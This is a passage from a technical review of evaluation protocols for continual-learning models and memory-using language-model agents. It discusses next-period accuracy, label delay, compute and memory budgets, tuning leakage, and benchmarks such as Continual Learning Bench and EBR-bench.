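Learner E has the lower final cost, but learner F adjusts faster and has less regret by December. If speed is measured by how long a learner's cost takes to come within 10% of the reference, F takes one monthly update and E takes two.

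The length of each phase affects such comparisons. In *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2026), an agent moves along a chain of seven positions, and the rewards at the two ends change every 50 episodes. One version of the agent readjusts within five episodes, a tenth of each phase. If the rewards changed every ten episodes, the same adjustment could take up half of each phase. The agent adjusts quickly partly because Anand and Precup gave it a separate input feature related to the location of the reward.

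For the ticket firm, learner F's lead of 800 shrinks by 200 a month after December. By the end of April the two learners have the same regret, and after that E is ahead. The firm should choose F if management usually revises its costs every six months, and E if the new costs are likely to last for years.

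## Setting rules for timing, computing, memory and tuning

The comparison of learners E and F assumes that staff have confirmed every ticket by the end of the month and that both learners finish training before the next month begins. Even if a test uses real tickets, its rules may let a learner train on labels that weren't available yet, compute without a time limit, or use settings that someone chose after seeing the whole year.

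### Testing on the next period

*The CLEAR Benchmark* measures how much a random split of each time period overstates a model's performance. It uses 7.8 million photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, divided by upload date into 11 periods. Ten of the periods each have 3,300 labeled photographs, 300 for each of 11 classes. Ten classes are subjects whose appearance changes over the years, such as computers, cameras and dresses, and the last is a background class.

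The usual protocol trains on 70% of a period's labeled photographs and tests on the other 30%. The alternative is to test on the following period, which gives the entries just above the diagonal of the accuracy matrix. With N periods:

Next-period accuracy = (1/(N−1)) · Σ_{i=1..N−1} R(i,i+1)

Both scores in the table are percentages. In the last column, the learner trains on all 3,300 photographs, since none need to be held back when the test uses the next period.

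| Method | Same period, training on 70% | Next period, training on 70% | Next period, training on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 77.8 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| Replay | 77.3 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| EWC | 76.6 | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| GDumb | 66.0 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| Replay on pretrained features | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 |

The nine methods that trained a network from scratch lost 1.7 to 2.8 points of accuracy when tested on the next period instead of a random split. With pretrained features, accuracy dropped by 0.5 to 1.2 points. A random split therefore overestimates accuracy on this data. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, though, so using a random split would not lead anyone to choose the wrong method.

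Accuracy falls further as more time passes after training. A classifier trained on the first period scored 90% on that period and 82% on the tenth. The interval between training and testing should therefore match how long a version will be in use. One month is right for the ticket firm, but it would be too short if the firm updated its classifier once a year.

Training on all the photographs more than made up for the loss in most cases, but the improvement comes from having 43% more examples and doesn't mean that the change over time stopped mattering. Using all the photographs for training also leaves none from earlier periods to measure forgetting with. The firm avoids this problem by holding out a small sample of each month's tickets.

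### When copying the last label scores well

If the periods shrink to a single item or batch, next-period accuracy becomes online accuracy. Neighbouring items in a real stream often share a label, and a learner can exploit this without learning anything about the inputs. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* demonstrates this problem using a "blind" classifier, which predicts the most common label among the last few items without using the images.

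On CGLM, a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, the blind classifier repeated the previous label and was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, predicting the most common of the last ten labels gave 17%, compared with 2% for the random baseline. Short runs of the same label are enough to produce these scores. Copying the previous label fails once per run, so if the average run length is L, its accuracy is 1 − 1/L. A score of 50% means that the average run in CGLM is two photographs long.

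Neural networks can develop the same tendency. The table compares two ways of choosing training images for the same kind of network. Retention here is the final network's accuracy on held-out images from the whole stream.

| Training images | CGLM, online accuracy | CGLM, retention | CLOC, online accuracy | CLOC, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most recent | 78% | 7% | 24% | 1% |
| A random sample of all past images | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

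Judged by online accuracy alone, training on the most recent images looks far better, although the resulting network has lost almost everything else.

The proposed remedy is near-future accuracy, which skips S items before testing:

a_t = 1[ŷ_{t+1+S} = y_{t+1+S}]

The evaluator sets S to the smallest number at which the blind classifier does no better than chance. This is 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC, where it covers about one and a third days of uploads. On CGLM, networks trained on the most recent images lost about 70 points under this measure. Networks trained on random past images scored about the same as before, and therefore scored higher than those trained on recent images.

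*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* calls the shared labels spurious, which is too strong for some deployments. During an outage, many consecutive tickets do belong in Technical, and a classifier that knew the last hour's labels could use them. The ticket firm's classifier can't, because it learns nothing between monthly updates, so a test that rewarded copying would measure an ability it will never use. Even where copying is legitimate, the blind classifier's score should appear next to the learner's, so readers can see how much of the accuracy requires reading the ticket.

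### A stream that does not wait

The usual way of computing online accuracy also assumes that the stream pauses while the learner trains. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* removes the pause. If a method takes k times as long to train on a batch as the stream takes to deliver one, it trains on one batch in k and misses the rest. While it trains, it has to predict with the last version of the model that finished training.

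The experimenters ran seven methods on CLOC. They set the speed of the stream so that plain replay could just keep up, and used each method's number of arithmetic operations to calculate how far it would fall behind. Some methods do a lot of extra computation. PoLRS trains three copies of the network to choose a learning rate, and GSS processes 1,280 additional stored images per batch to keep its memory diverse. The last two columns give average online accuracy (%) for two memory sizes.

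| Method | Cost relative to replay | Share of batches used | 10,000 stored images | 40,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1 | 100% | 18.1 | 20.3 |
| ACE | 1 | 100% | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| LwF | 1.33 | 75% | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| RWalk | 2 | 50% | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 33% | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| MIR | 2.5 | 40% | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| GSS | 6 | 17% | 8.0 | 9.1 |

The methods rank almost in order of compute, with those that need the least at the top. Methods that need more compute also trained on less data, so the experimenters ran a control that slowed replay down with extra training steps on each batch, until it missed as many batches as the method it was compared with. The slowed version still beat every method in these comparisons, by up to 3.5 points.

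They then slowed the stream so that each slower method could train on all the data. RWalk beat plain replay, but plain replay was idle half the time. When it used that time for more training, it overtook RWalk. With equal computing, plain replay also scored 9.5 points higher than PoLRS, 11 higher than MIR and 17 higher than GSS. If the comparison had only given every method as much time as it needed, RWalk would have looked like an improvement.

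Some of the penalty for slowness may be unrelated to tracking real change, because these are online accuracies. A delayed learner has not trained on the labels immediately before the item it has to predict, and on CLOC those labels alone can give up to 17% accuracy. This is less of a problem for the controls with equal delay or equal computing, since both methods in each pair have the same recent labels available. Repeating the main comparison with near-future accuracy would show how much of the penalty remains.

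The speed of the stream is also an assumption. At CLOC's 12,000 photographs a day, a batch of 128 took roughly 15 minutes to arrive, so a method that needs six times as much computation as replay would probably have kept up on ordinary hardware. The result applies to much faster streams. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* gives the example of Twitter, with 350,000 posts a minute. A method that trains on posts at a tenth of that rate would have a backlog of about 3.1 million by the time it finished one minute's worth.

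An evaluator can find k by dividing the time an update takes by the time available for it. If the ticket firm's update takes six hours and the next one is due in a month, k is below 0.01, so real-time evaluation would not change the firm's results.

### Labels that arrive late

Even a fast learner has to wait for labels. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the learner new unlabeled inputs at each step, along with the labels for the inputs from d steps earlier. The learner can therefore see what kind of data is arriving before it gets the labels.

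Accuracy fell significantly when the delay was long. Established ways of learning from the new unlabeled inputs (self-supervised learning and test-time adaptation) did no better than training on the late labels alone. In their experiments, Botos and colleagues matched the accuracy of a learner with no delay by training on the stored, labeled examples that most resembled the newest inputs.

Suppose staff at the ticket firm confirm each month's tickets a month late. The update at the end of month 4 then uses labels only up to month 3, all from before the new refund policy. The classifier therefore sends refund requests to Billing in both month 4 and month 5, making 2,000 mistakes instead of 1,000. Choosing stored examples by resemblance suits a change in the kinds of inputs that arrive, but here the correct labels changed. The method would not help and might do harm, because the stored tickets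 that most resemble a new refund request are old refund requests labelled Billing.

To reproduce the delay in a test, the firm should record the date staff confirmed each ticket and release its label to the learner on that date. This is more realistic than a fixed delay because staff probably take longest over difficult tickets, so the early labels would come mostly from easier ones and make the work look easier than it is.

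### Equal computing budgets

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, let the learner store everything but limit how much it can train. In one test, the learner starts with the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1K in memory and receives another 1.2 million, from 1,000 new classes, in 20 steps of 60,000. At each step it may train for 400 iterations of 1,500 images, or 600,000 images in total. After five steps this is 40% of the stored images, and after 20 steps it is 25%:

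600,000 / (1,200,000 + 5 × 60,000) = 0.40

600,000 / (1,200,000 + 20 × 60,000) = 0.25

A limit on computing also limits how much of its memory a learner can use, because the learner cannot revisit all the images it has stored within that limit.

The baseline uses its whole computing budget to train on images drawn at random from everything stored. Prabhu and colleagues compared it with other rules for choosing images, several forms of distillation, and methods that correct the output layer. They tried presenting the images in random order, by class and by time. None of the established methods beat the baseline, and the gap widened as they tightened the budget. The finding held when they divided the stream into 200 steps. Training just a small part of the network could match the baseline, but only with a strong pretrained model.

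All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, so the results provide little evidence about networks trained from scratch. An evaluator who adopts this kind of budget should also check how much computation each iteration takes. According to the figures in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, LwF needs a third more computation per batch than replay, so it should get 300 iterations if replay gets 400.

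### A control that retrains on the memory alone

GDumb, which Prabhu, Torr and Dokania proposed in 2020, trains only on the examples it has stored. If a more elaborate continual learning method with the same memory does no better, its score is no evidence that learning from the stream in order helped. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues call GDumb "degenerate but well-performing" and attribute its success to tests that don't firmly limit computation at each step.

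On CLEAR, where every replay method could store one period's worth of training images, GDumb scored 66.0% and replay scored 77.3%. With pretrained features, the scores were 85.5% and 91.7%. *The CLEAR Benchmark* suggests that the photographs change gradually, so what a network learned from earlier periods remains useful, and GDumb discards it each time. GDumb's lower score is a good sign for the benchmark because it suggests that a learner benefits from continuing from its previous state.

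GDumb is an informative control only if memory is really limited. If the ticket firm kept all its tickets, GDumb would be close to ordinary joint training, which the firm could easily run once a month. A continual learning method would then be worth using only if it needed less compute or was more accurate on recent tickets.

### One pass, equal memory and mixed tasks

*LibContinual* removes three common assumptions in turn. Its developers first reproduced 19 methods under their original conditions, and most came within two points of their published accuracy.

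The first assumption is that the learner can go over a task's data as often as it likes. The developers removed this assumption by allowing only a single pass, in batches of ten images. The table shows the single-pass results for CIFAR-100 beside the reproduced ones, in per cent. The two sets of runs may differ in other settings, such as the number of stored images, so small differences in results mean little.

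| Method | Starts from a pretrained network | Score | Many passes | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | No | Average incremental accuracy | 44.9 | 13.5 |
| iCaRL | No | Average incremental accuracy | 63.7 | 19.7 |
| WA | No | Final average accuracy | 51.6 | 9.5 |
| CodaPrompt | Yes | Final average accuracy | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| RanPAC | Yes | Final average accuracy | 91.8 | 88.1 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | Yes | Final average accuracy | 78.9 | 79.4 |

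The methods that start from random weights lose most of their accuracy. Much of this loss comes from failing to learn rather than from forgetting, because one pass over a few thousand images is too little to train a network from scratch. The pretrained methods lose little, but they begin with useful features and adjust only small additional parts. The comparison therefore shows the value of pretraining more clearly than the value of any continual learning method. To compare the methods themselves, an evaluator should start them all from the same network.

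An easy dataset can hide differences between the pretrained methods. After one pass, DualPrompt and MoE-Adapter4CL are about three points apart on CIFAR-100, at 76.2% and 79.4%. On the harder ImageNet-R, they score 62.8% and 86.6%.

The second assumption is that memory needs no common measure. Some methods store images, while others store features, copies of the network, added weights or prompts (small sets of learned values that steer a frozen network). *LibContinual* converts all of these into megabytes. With 2,000 stored images of 32 by 32 pixels, iCaRL uses 8.0 MB beyond the working network, of which 6.1 MB is for the images and 1.9 MB is for a saved copy of the network. Under a rule that limits only the number of stored images, GPM's memory would count as zero, because it stores none. But the features GPM keeps to protect old tasks take up 23.4 MB, enough for about 7,600 of iCaRL's images.

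Raising iCaRL's memory limit on CIFAR-10 from 4 MB to 100 MB increased its accuracy from about 35% to 91%. But the whole training set takes up only about 154 MB, so at the upper limit iCaRL could keep nearly two thirds of the data. WA reached 82% with about the same amount of memory. The pretrained methods needed less. RanPAC scored 90.6% on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB, and on another dataset it gained just over one percentage point when its memory grew from 16 MB to 439 MB.

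These budgets don't count the working network, so they favour methods built on a large pretrained one. *LibContinual* reports more than 440 MB for one method, L2P, in its results but about 0.5 MB in its worked example, so L2P's place in the comparison is unreliable.

The third assumption is that the classes in a task have something in common. The developers used five image collections, including handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. In one arrangement, each collection was a task. In the other, they pooled the classes from all five collections and randomly divided them into new tasks, so a task might contain the digit 7 along with dogs and airplanes. The table gives final average accuracy in per cent.

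| Method | One collection per task | Shuffled classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 87.1 | 58.0 | −29.1 |
| InfLoRA | 83.7 | 57.1 | −26.5 |
| DualPrompt | 73.5 | 52.8 | −20.7 |
| WA | 83.6 | 71.5 | −12.1 |
| iCaRL | 81.2 | 81.8 | +0.6 |
| LwF | 39.8 | 54.9 | +15.1 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.9 | 76.8 | +23.8 |

After shuffling, 15 of the 20 entries in the full comparison fell and five rose. *LibContinual* concludes that the methods with large drops had relied on what the classes of a task share. MoE-Adapter4CL sends different inputs to different small modules, which may be why a mixed task suits it. Results also varied more between runs after shuffling. InfLoRA's standard deviation rose from 0.9 to 9.3 points, although its drop is much larger than that.

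Shuffling makes each task draw on several collections, so consecutive tasks also look more alike than a task of digits followed by a task of photographs. This could explain part of the improvement in LwF, which is designed to preserve its old outputs while it trains on new images. The drops are measured against a sequence of five unrelated collections, so they don't show how shuffling would affect Split CIFAR-100. The shuffled arrangement is closer to the ticket firm's situation, where tickets on every subject arrive together.

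### Whether computing or storage should be scarce

These tests differ in which resource they limit. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* puts no limit on storage, and Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues make the same choice, arguing that storage costs far less than training. *LibContinual* considers deployments where storage is restricted. A robot or a small device may have to process each sensor reading immediately and discard it, and privacy rules may forbid a company from storing its users' raw data.

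Each position is right for the deployments it addresses, and the choice between them affects which method wins. When *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* allowed ten updates per batch on CGLM, the best method was CosineFC, a form of replay with a modified output layer, at 38% near-future accuracy. With one update per batch, the best was ACM, at 29%. ACM compares each new image with the stored features of earlier ones instead of training a network, which takes very little training but requires storage for the features. A test that also limited storage might have produced a third winner.

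In the real-time comparison on CLOC, quadrupling the memory improved replay by about two points and left the ranking of methods unchanged. The methods that used the least and the most compute differed by 11 points. Compute mattered more than memory in that comparison, but both memory sizes were tiny fractions of the 39 million images. On CIFAR-10, a larger memory more than doubled iCaRL's accuracy.

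The limits should therefore come from the deployment. An app that learns its user's typing habits on a phone has little storage and limited battery power. A service that screens millions of posts an hour has plenty of storage but very little time per post. The ticket firm has enough storage and time but too few staff hours to confirm labels, so its test should fix the number of confirmed tickets per month and allow any method that can finish overnight. An evaluator who doesn't know whether storage or time will be limited can test a low and a high setting of each, using four runs per method, to see whether the ranking depends on them.

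### Choosing settings without seeing the future

Most methods have settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the weight on old examples or the strength of a penalty. If the evaluator runs the whole stream with several values and reports the best result, information about the future leaks into the test. The learner in month 1 then uses a setting chosen with data from as late as month 12, which would not have been available in month 1.

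If the ticket firm uses learning without forgetting, someone who tunes it on the full year will find that the weight on matching the old model has to stay below 1.25, because the year includes the new refund policy. The firm didn't have that information in January.

Hyperparameter settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* found that RWalk's published penalty of 0.1 was far too small for CLOC, where 2 worked best. PoLRS's inventors had tested it in a slightly different set-up with extra information. The paper found that without this information, PoLRS did no better than replay with suitable settings.

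Trying many settings also produces high scores by luck. Suppose two methods are equally good whatever their settings, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. A method with three settings and four values for each has 64 combinations, and the best of 64 runs will be about 2.3 points above the average. A baseline with one setting and four values has four runs, and the best will be about one point above the average. The method with more settings therefore appears more than a point better than the baseline. Evaluators should give every method the same number of trials and count the trials towards its computing budget.

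One way to prevent the leak is to choose the settings on an early part of the stream and leave that part out of the score. The real-time comparison used the first 5% of CLOC for this, nearly two million images from about five months. This works if the early part contains the kinds of change that come later. For the ticket firm, the first 5% of the year is 18 days in January, before the new policy or any new product.

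In a two-phase test, the evaluator tunes each method on one complete stream, then runs it with the same settings on another stream with similar kinds of change. Only the second run counts, so a setting that did well on the first stream by luck is unlikely to keep its advantage.

A learner may also tune its own settings during training, using only past data. PoLRS tunes its learning rate this way, using three times as much computation as replay. The firm could do something similar at the end of each month by checking which of several settings would have worked best on that month's tickets and using that setting the next month.

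For a two-phase test, the firm can tune on last year's tickets and score on this year's. If no policy changed last year, the tuning will favour settings that preserve old answers, and the classifier will be slow to learn the new refund policy. The firm can correct for this by moving another kind of ticket to a new queue partway through last year's records. It should choose the kind of ticket and the month at random, because copying the refund change would tune the classifier with knowledge of this year's policy, which the two-phase test is meant to prevent.

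## Testing language-model agents that learn in use

The ticket firm could replace its classifier with an agent built on a language model. Before routing a ticket, the agent might look up the customer's account, search the firm's policy documents and read its own notes on similar tickets. It could also learn from each correction on the day staff make it, instead of waiting for the monthly update. But the agent is harder to test, because what it learns may be stored in several places, and tickets that are new to the firm may resemble text in the model's training data.

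### Where an agent keeps its experience

An agent can keep experience in its context, in an external memory or in the weights of its model. The context is the text that the model reads before it answers. If it includes earlier tickets and staff corrections, the model can use them without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning (ICL). The largest current models can read about a million tokens (short pieces of text). When the context fills up, many systems compact it by replacing the history with a summary, which loses some details.

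An external memory is a store outside the model, such as a file of notes or a searchable database. It can hold far more than the model's context window, but an entry helps only if the agent retrieves it when relevant. Training the weights on past records avoids the need for retrieval, but it can cause the forgetting that most continual learning benchmarks measure.

The choice of storage affects how easily the firm can correct the agent. After the refund policy changes, staff can search an external memory for notes about refunds and delete the outdated ones. They can't do this if the agent stored the old policy in its weights, because no single weight contains it.

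*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) applies one definition of continual learning to systems that change their weights and systems that change their stored state. This also makes sense for an evaluator, because a customer sees only where the ticket went, not which part of the system changed. The test should therefore cover the whole system, including the model, its memory and the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools).

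### Tasks that prior training does not give away

A randomly initialised network has seen no digits before its first run on Split MNIST, but a language model has been trained on much of the public web, so an experimenter can rarely be sure that a test input or its correct answer is new to the model. Researchers call test material that appears in training data "contamination". The training data may include the questions, the answers or only the conventions that the model is supposed to discover. For example, a model might start sending refund requests to the retention team before anyone mentions the new policy, because its training data described other companies that do so, and an experimenter could mistake this for fast learning.

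Asawa and colleagues admit a task to *Continual Learning Bench* only if it meets three criteria. First, the task must have headroom, meaning that every system starts well below the maximum score because general training does not supply what the task requires. Second, its individual problems, called instances, must share a structure that nobody explains to the agent. Third, earlier instances must provide information, such as error messages or failed tests, that is useful in later ones. Six tasks met these criteria, with 301 instances in total.

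| Task | Instances | What the agent does | What it can discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | Fixes bugs in two Python projects | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | Reports which radio frequencies are in use | Transmitters that are silent at the moment |
| Cohort Studies | 20 | Estimates survival for 36 groups of patients | Causes of survival that five biased studies share |
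| Database Exploration | 40 | Answers questions about product reviews | Table names, units and formats |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 | Plays hands against programmed opponents | Each opponent's fixed habits |
| Sales Prediction | 12 | Forecasts furniture sales for five years | Stable growth rates and effects of price |

Several of these tasks are well protected against contamination. The disease in Cohort Studies and the furniture retailer in Sales Prediction are fictional, and the database uses real product data but disguises the column names. Codebase Adaptation is less protected because its bugs come from two public projects, tablib and tenacity. A model's training data may include both the code and the fixes. A model that can already locate the main code has less to learn from the first few bugs.

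In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, instead relies on the obscurity of a board game that agents play repeatedly. The agents receive the rules, but few players have published advice on how to do well. The game requires both long-term planning and sound decisions each turn. It consists mostly of cards, so difficulty with images should not be the main obstacle.

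An obscure game may not stay unfamiliar to models. In its launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI considers it plausible that focused training would raise scores on this and similar games. A developer could do this without copying any test items. An evaluator can also use events that happened after a model's training data ends. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes one such format, FutureSim, in which an agent forecasts world events from news received in chronological order. The test needs more recent news for each new model.

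### Separating learning from prior ability

A strong model can score well throughout a test without learning anything from it. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice on the same instances. The stateful version keeps its experience from earlier instances, while the stateless version starts afresh each time. Gain on instance t is the difference between their rewards:

g_t = r_t(stateful) − r_t(stateless)

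The six tasks use different units, so the benchmark divides average gain by the largest gain that was possible:

Normalised gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) / (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

Normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves through experience. If the maximum is 1, an agent that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. An agent that improves from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a normalised gain of 25%, although it is far more useful. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which measures how far a system gets from GPT-5.4's average without experience towards the maximum.

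Cohort Studies shows why both scores are necessary. A reward of zero means the agent did no better than it would have by predicting the study's average survival for every group of patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a total reward of −1.58 without experience and −0.78 with it. Its gain of 0.80 was the highest of the 12 systems, but its reward was the lowest. The same model without the notepad scored 0.58 without experience, so most of the notepad system's gain was a recovery from an unusually bad start.

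The stateless run also reveals some contamination, since a model that already knows a project's code should score well without experience. But it won't reveal all of it, because a few files in the context might prompt the model to recall the rest of a project from its training. The gain score would count this recall as learning.

Asawa and colleagues also ran each stateless baseline only once, although they ran nearly all the systems five times on each task, in different orders where the task allowed it. Their margins of error for gain therefore reflect differences between the stateful runs but not chance variation in the baseline. An evaluator with a limited budget would do better to run the stateful system and the baseline three times each than to run the stateful system five times and the baseline once.

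Epoch AI measures learning in a similar way. An agent plays ten times, and its score is the better of the last two playthroughs. In a separate run, the agent plays only twice and knows that both results count. The learning score is the difference between the first run's score and the better result from the second. People can't start afresh, so Epoch compared their last two playthroughs with their first two. This could exaggerate human learning if players treated early games as practice, although Epoch found no sign of this in the records.

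### Whether memory systems help

The table gives results for seven of the 12 systems in *Continual Learning Bench*. Plain ICL keeps the whole history in context for as long as it fits. The notepad version has the model rewrite a set of notes as it works. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE updates a collection of lessons after each instance. Claude Code is a programming agent that compacts its history. Reward and gain are normalised percentages, averaged over the six tasks, with 95% margins of error. Cost is for one run through all six tasks.

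| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ICL | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Plain ICL | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Plain ICL | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.60 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
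| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.50 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain ICL outperforms systems designed to manage memory. Their evidence for this is good in the case of ACE, which cost the most of any system and gained 8.6%, but much weaker in the case of Mem0. When both used GPT-5.4, Mem0 and plain ICL had almost identical gains and costs, and the difference in their rewards was well within the margins of error.

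The leading average also depends heavily on Sales Prediction. The gains of plain ICL with Claude Sonnet 4.6, recalculated from the totals for each task, were 71% on Sales Prediction, 25% on Database Exploration, 24% on Blind Spectrum Monitoring, 23% on Codebase Adaptation, 7% on Cohort Studies and 3% on Exploitable Poker. Without Sales Prediction, its average would be 16.3%, compared with 15.8% for Mem0 with GPT-5.4. The result on the task most like the reader's own work is therefore a better first guide to choosing a memory system than the average.

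Memory can make an agent worse. In Exploitable Poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) over 120 hands when it treated every hand separately, but only 115 with the notepad. Notes can also reflect too little evidence. In Sales Prediction, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. A year later it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580. Each time, it reacted to the latest result and ignored the longer record.

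Agents may also fail to use what they have stored. By the fifteenth instance of Cohort Studies, one agent had seen three earlier studies with variables that the current study lacked. But it assumed these belonged to some other study, so it gave the same three survival figures for 28 of the 36 groups. Its notes contained relevant evidence, so a larger memory would not have helped.

These comparisons cover only systems that keep experience in context or external memory. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that they tested none that update their weights and that the tasks are short. Their public leaderboard also lists 12 systems, but some results differ from the paper's. The leader's gain is slightly lower, at 24.1%, the same as Claude Code's. Claude Opus 4.7 with plain ICL has a reward of 18.3%, close behind the top three, compared with 10.2% in the paper. A change of that size for the same system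 and model is a reason not to rely on small differences in rank.

Snorkel AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI systems, helped fund the benchmark and hosts the leaderboard. Four of the paper's ten authors list it as an affiliation. The company stands to profit from demand for expert-checked tests, but none of the systems compared is its own.

How tasks relate to each other also affects which memory design looks best. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task stream in coding, research and language reasoning. Compositional streams are designed so that later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, which naive streams don't guarantee. The compositional streams showed more clearly which memory designs could learn, while the naive streams did little to distinguish them. Gains were often small on naive streams and held-out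 tasks, and memory sometimes lowered performance.

The result makes sense, because even a perfect memory is useless if nothing in it applies to the next task. But a compositional stream can make memory look more valuable than it would be in a deployment where reuse is rare. The ticket firm could estimate how often reuse occurs by asking staff whether an earlier case would have helped with each of 200 recent tickets. The streams also draw on public test sets, including versions of BigCodeBench and HumanEval, according to a summary of the work by Shu and colleagues. The models may have been trained on some of these problems, which would leave less for the memory to contribute.

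*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) likewise links its tasks, with 100 related subtasks in each of five domains. Working through them in sequence generally improved performance, but by amounts that varied widely between models and domains. Later subtasks are harder, so a falling score would not show that learning had stopped. The evaluator has to compare the score on each subtask with the score from a run that starts afresh.

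### Practice at a single game

In the first results from EBR-bench, which Epoch AI reported in July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of the same game, even though repeated play should be a favourable case if memory helps most when tasks are closely related. All three models stayed far below an experienced human player, who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models did better than older ones only because they started at a higher level.

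Epoch AI also measured how the agents played. Mistakes in the game cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so their days were about half as long as an expert's. They also tried few kinds of deck, although the choice of deck can roughly double the highest possible score. When Epoch gave the agents an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor notes were only part of the problem. The agents also made limited use of good notes. A more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

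These results soon went out of date. By October 2026, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models completed two or three more. Epoch AI describes this as a modest improvement in learning through notes. *Continual Learning Bench* tests systems that use older models, the newest from April 2026, so their low gains may also be out of date.

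A technical setting can affect an agent's score as much as practice does. Epoch AI compared two limits on how much context an agent could accumulate before compacting it. With the smaller limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, equivalent to nearly three of the 21 objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. An evaluator who changed this limit between models could mistake its effect for a difference in learning.

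In an outside audit of the first version, Generality Labs praised the game as a test but thought the set-up probably understated what agents could learn. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes, and it suggested regular steps for reorganising them. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping notes in order part of the ability being measured. Both positions are reasonable, but adding the steps would change the test from measuring what a user gets from an unaided agent to measuring what an agent can learn with help.

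High scores can also come from a narrow discovery. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which the best human player had also used. Finding it is an achievement, but the card lets a player skip much of the planning that the benchmark is meant to test, so Epoch removed it from the game. Epoch reran three other leading models without the card and found no significant effect on their scores.

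### Changes in answers, inputs and goals

The clearest change of correct answers in *Continual Learning Bench* is the database migration after question 20. It is more varied than a simple renaming of tables. Asawa and colleagues describe four changes:

| Part of the database | Change | What may happen to an agent that relies on old knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics prices | A new column has updated prices, and the old column remains | The old query still runs but returns outdated prices |
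| Office product reviews | A new column for verified purchases is 70% complete | A switch to the new column loses 30% of the rows |
| Musical instrument reviews | Dates move to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old entries disappear | The old query still runs but misses reviews |
| Musical instrument attributes | The table becomes a "legacy" table with fewer rows, and a new one replaces it | A query with the old table name may fail |

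The price change most resembles the firm's refund policy. The same question now has a different correct answer, and the old method gives no error. The agent discovers the problem only if it inspects the database again or learns that its answer was wrong.

Checking has a cost, because each exploratory query uses one fifteenth of the reward for a question. Suppose an agent believes that it can answer correctly with one query, for a reward of 14/15. A second query to check for changes would lower this to 13/15, while a wrong answer earns nothing. If p is the probability that the old knowledge is outdated, and a check would always reveal the problem, checking is worthwhile when:

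13/15 > (1 − p) · 14/15

This is true when p is above 1/14, or about 7%. With one migration in 40 questions, an agent has little reason to check before every answer, but it should check after a surprising result. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

In Blind Spectrum Monitoring, by contrast, old knowledge never becomes wrong. The agent has to report every transmitter in a band of radio frequencies, including those that are silent. Five wide channels dominate the first 30 scans, four narrow ones begin to appear in the next 30, and all 13 channels are active in the last 30. The scorer uses all 13 channels from the first scan onward, so the correct answer stays the same while more of it becomes visible. Asawa and colleagues call this drift "epistemic rather than real". An agent that never deletes anything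 would do well in this task but badly after the migration.

Because the ground truth is fixed, an agent could earn the maximum reward only by reporting all 13 channels on the first scan, before most of them had appeared. Normalised gain therefore understates how much of the available information an agent has learned. The stateless baseline is unusually clear, however. It averaged 0.22 for all 12 systems, since a system that sees only the current scan cannot detect silent transmitters.

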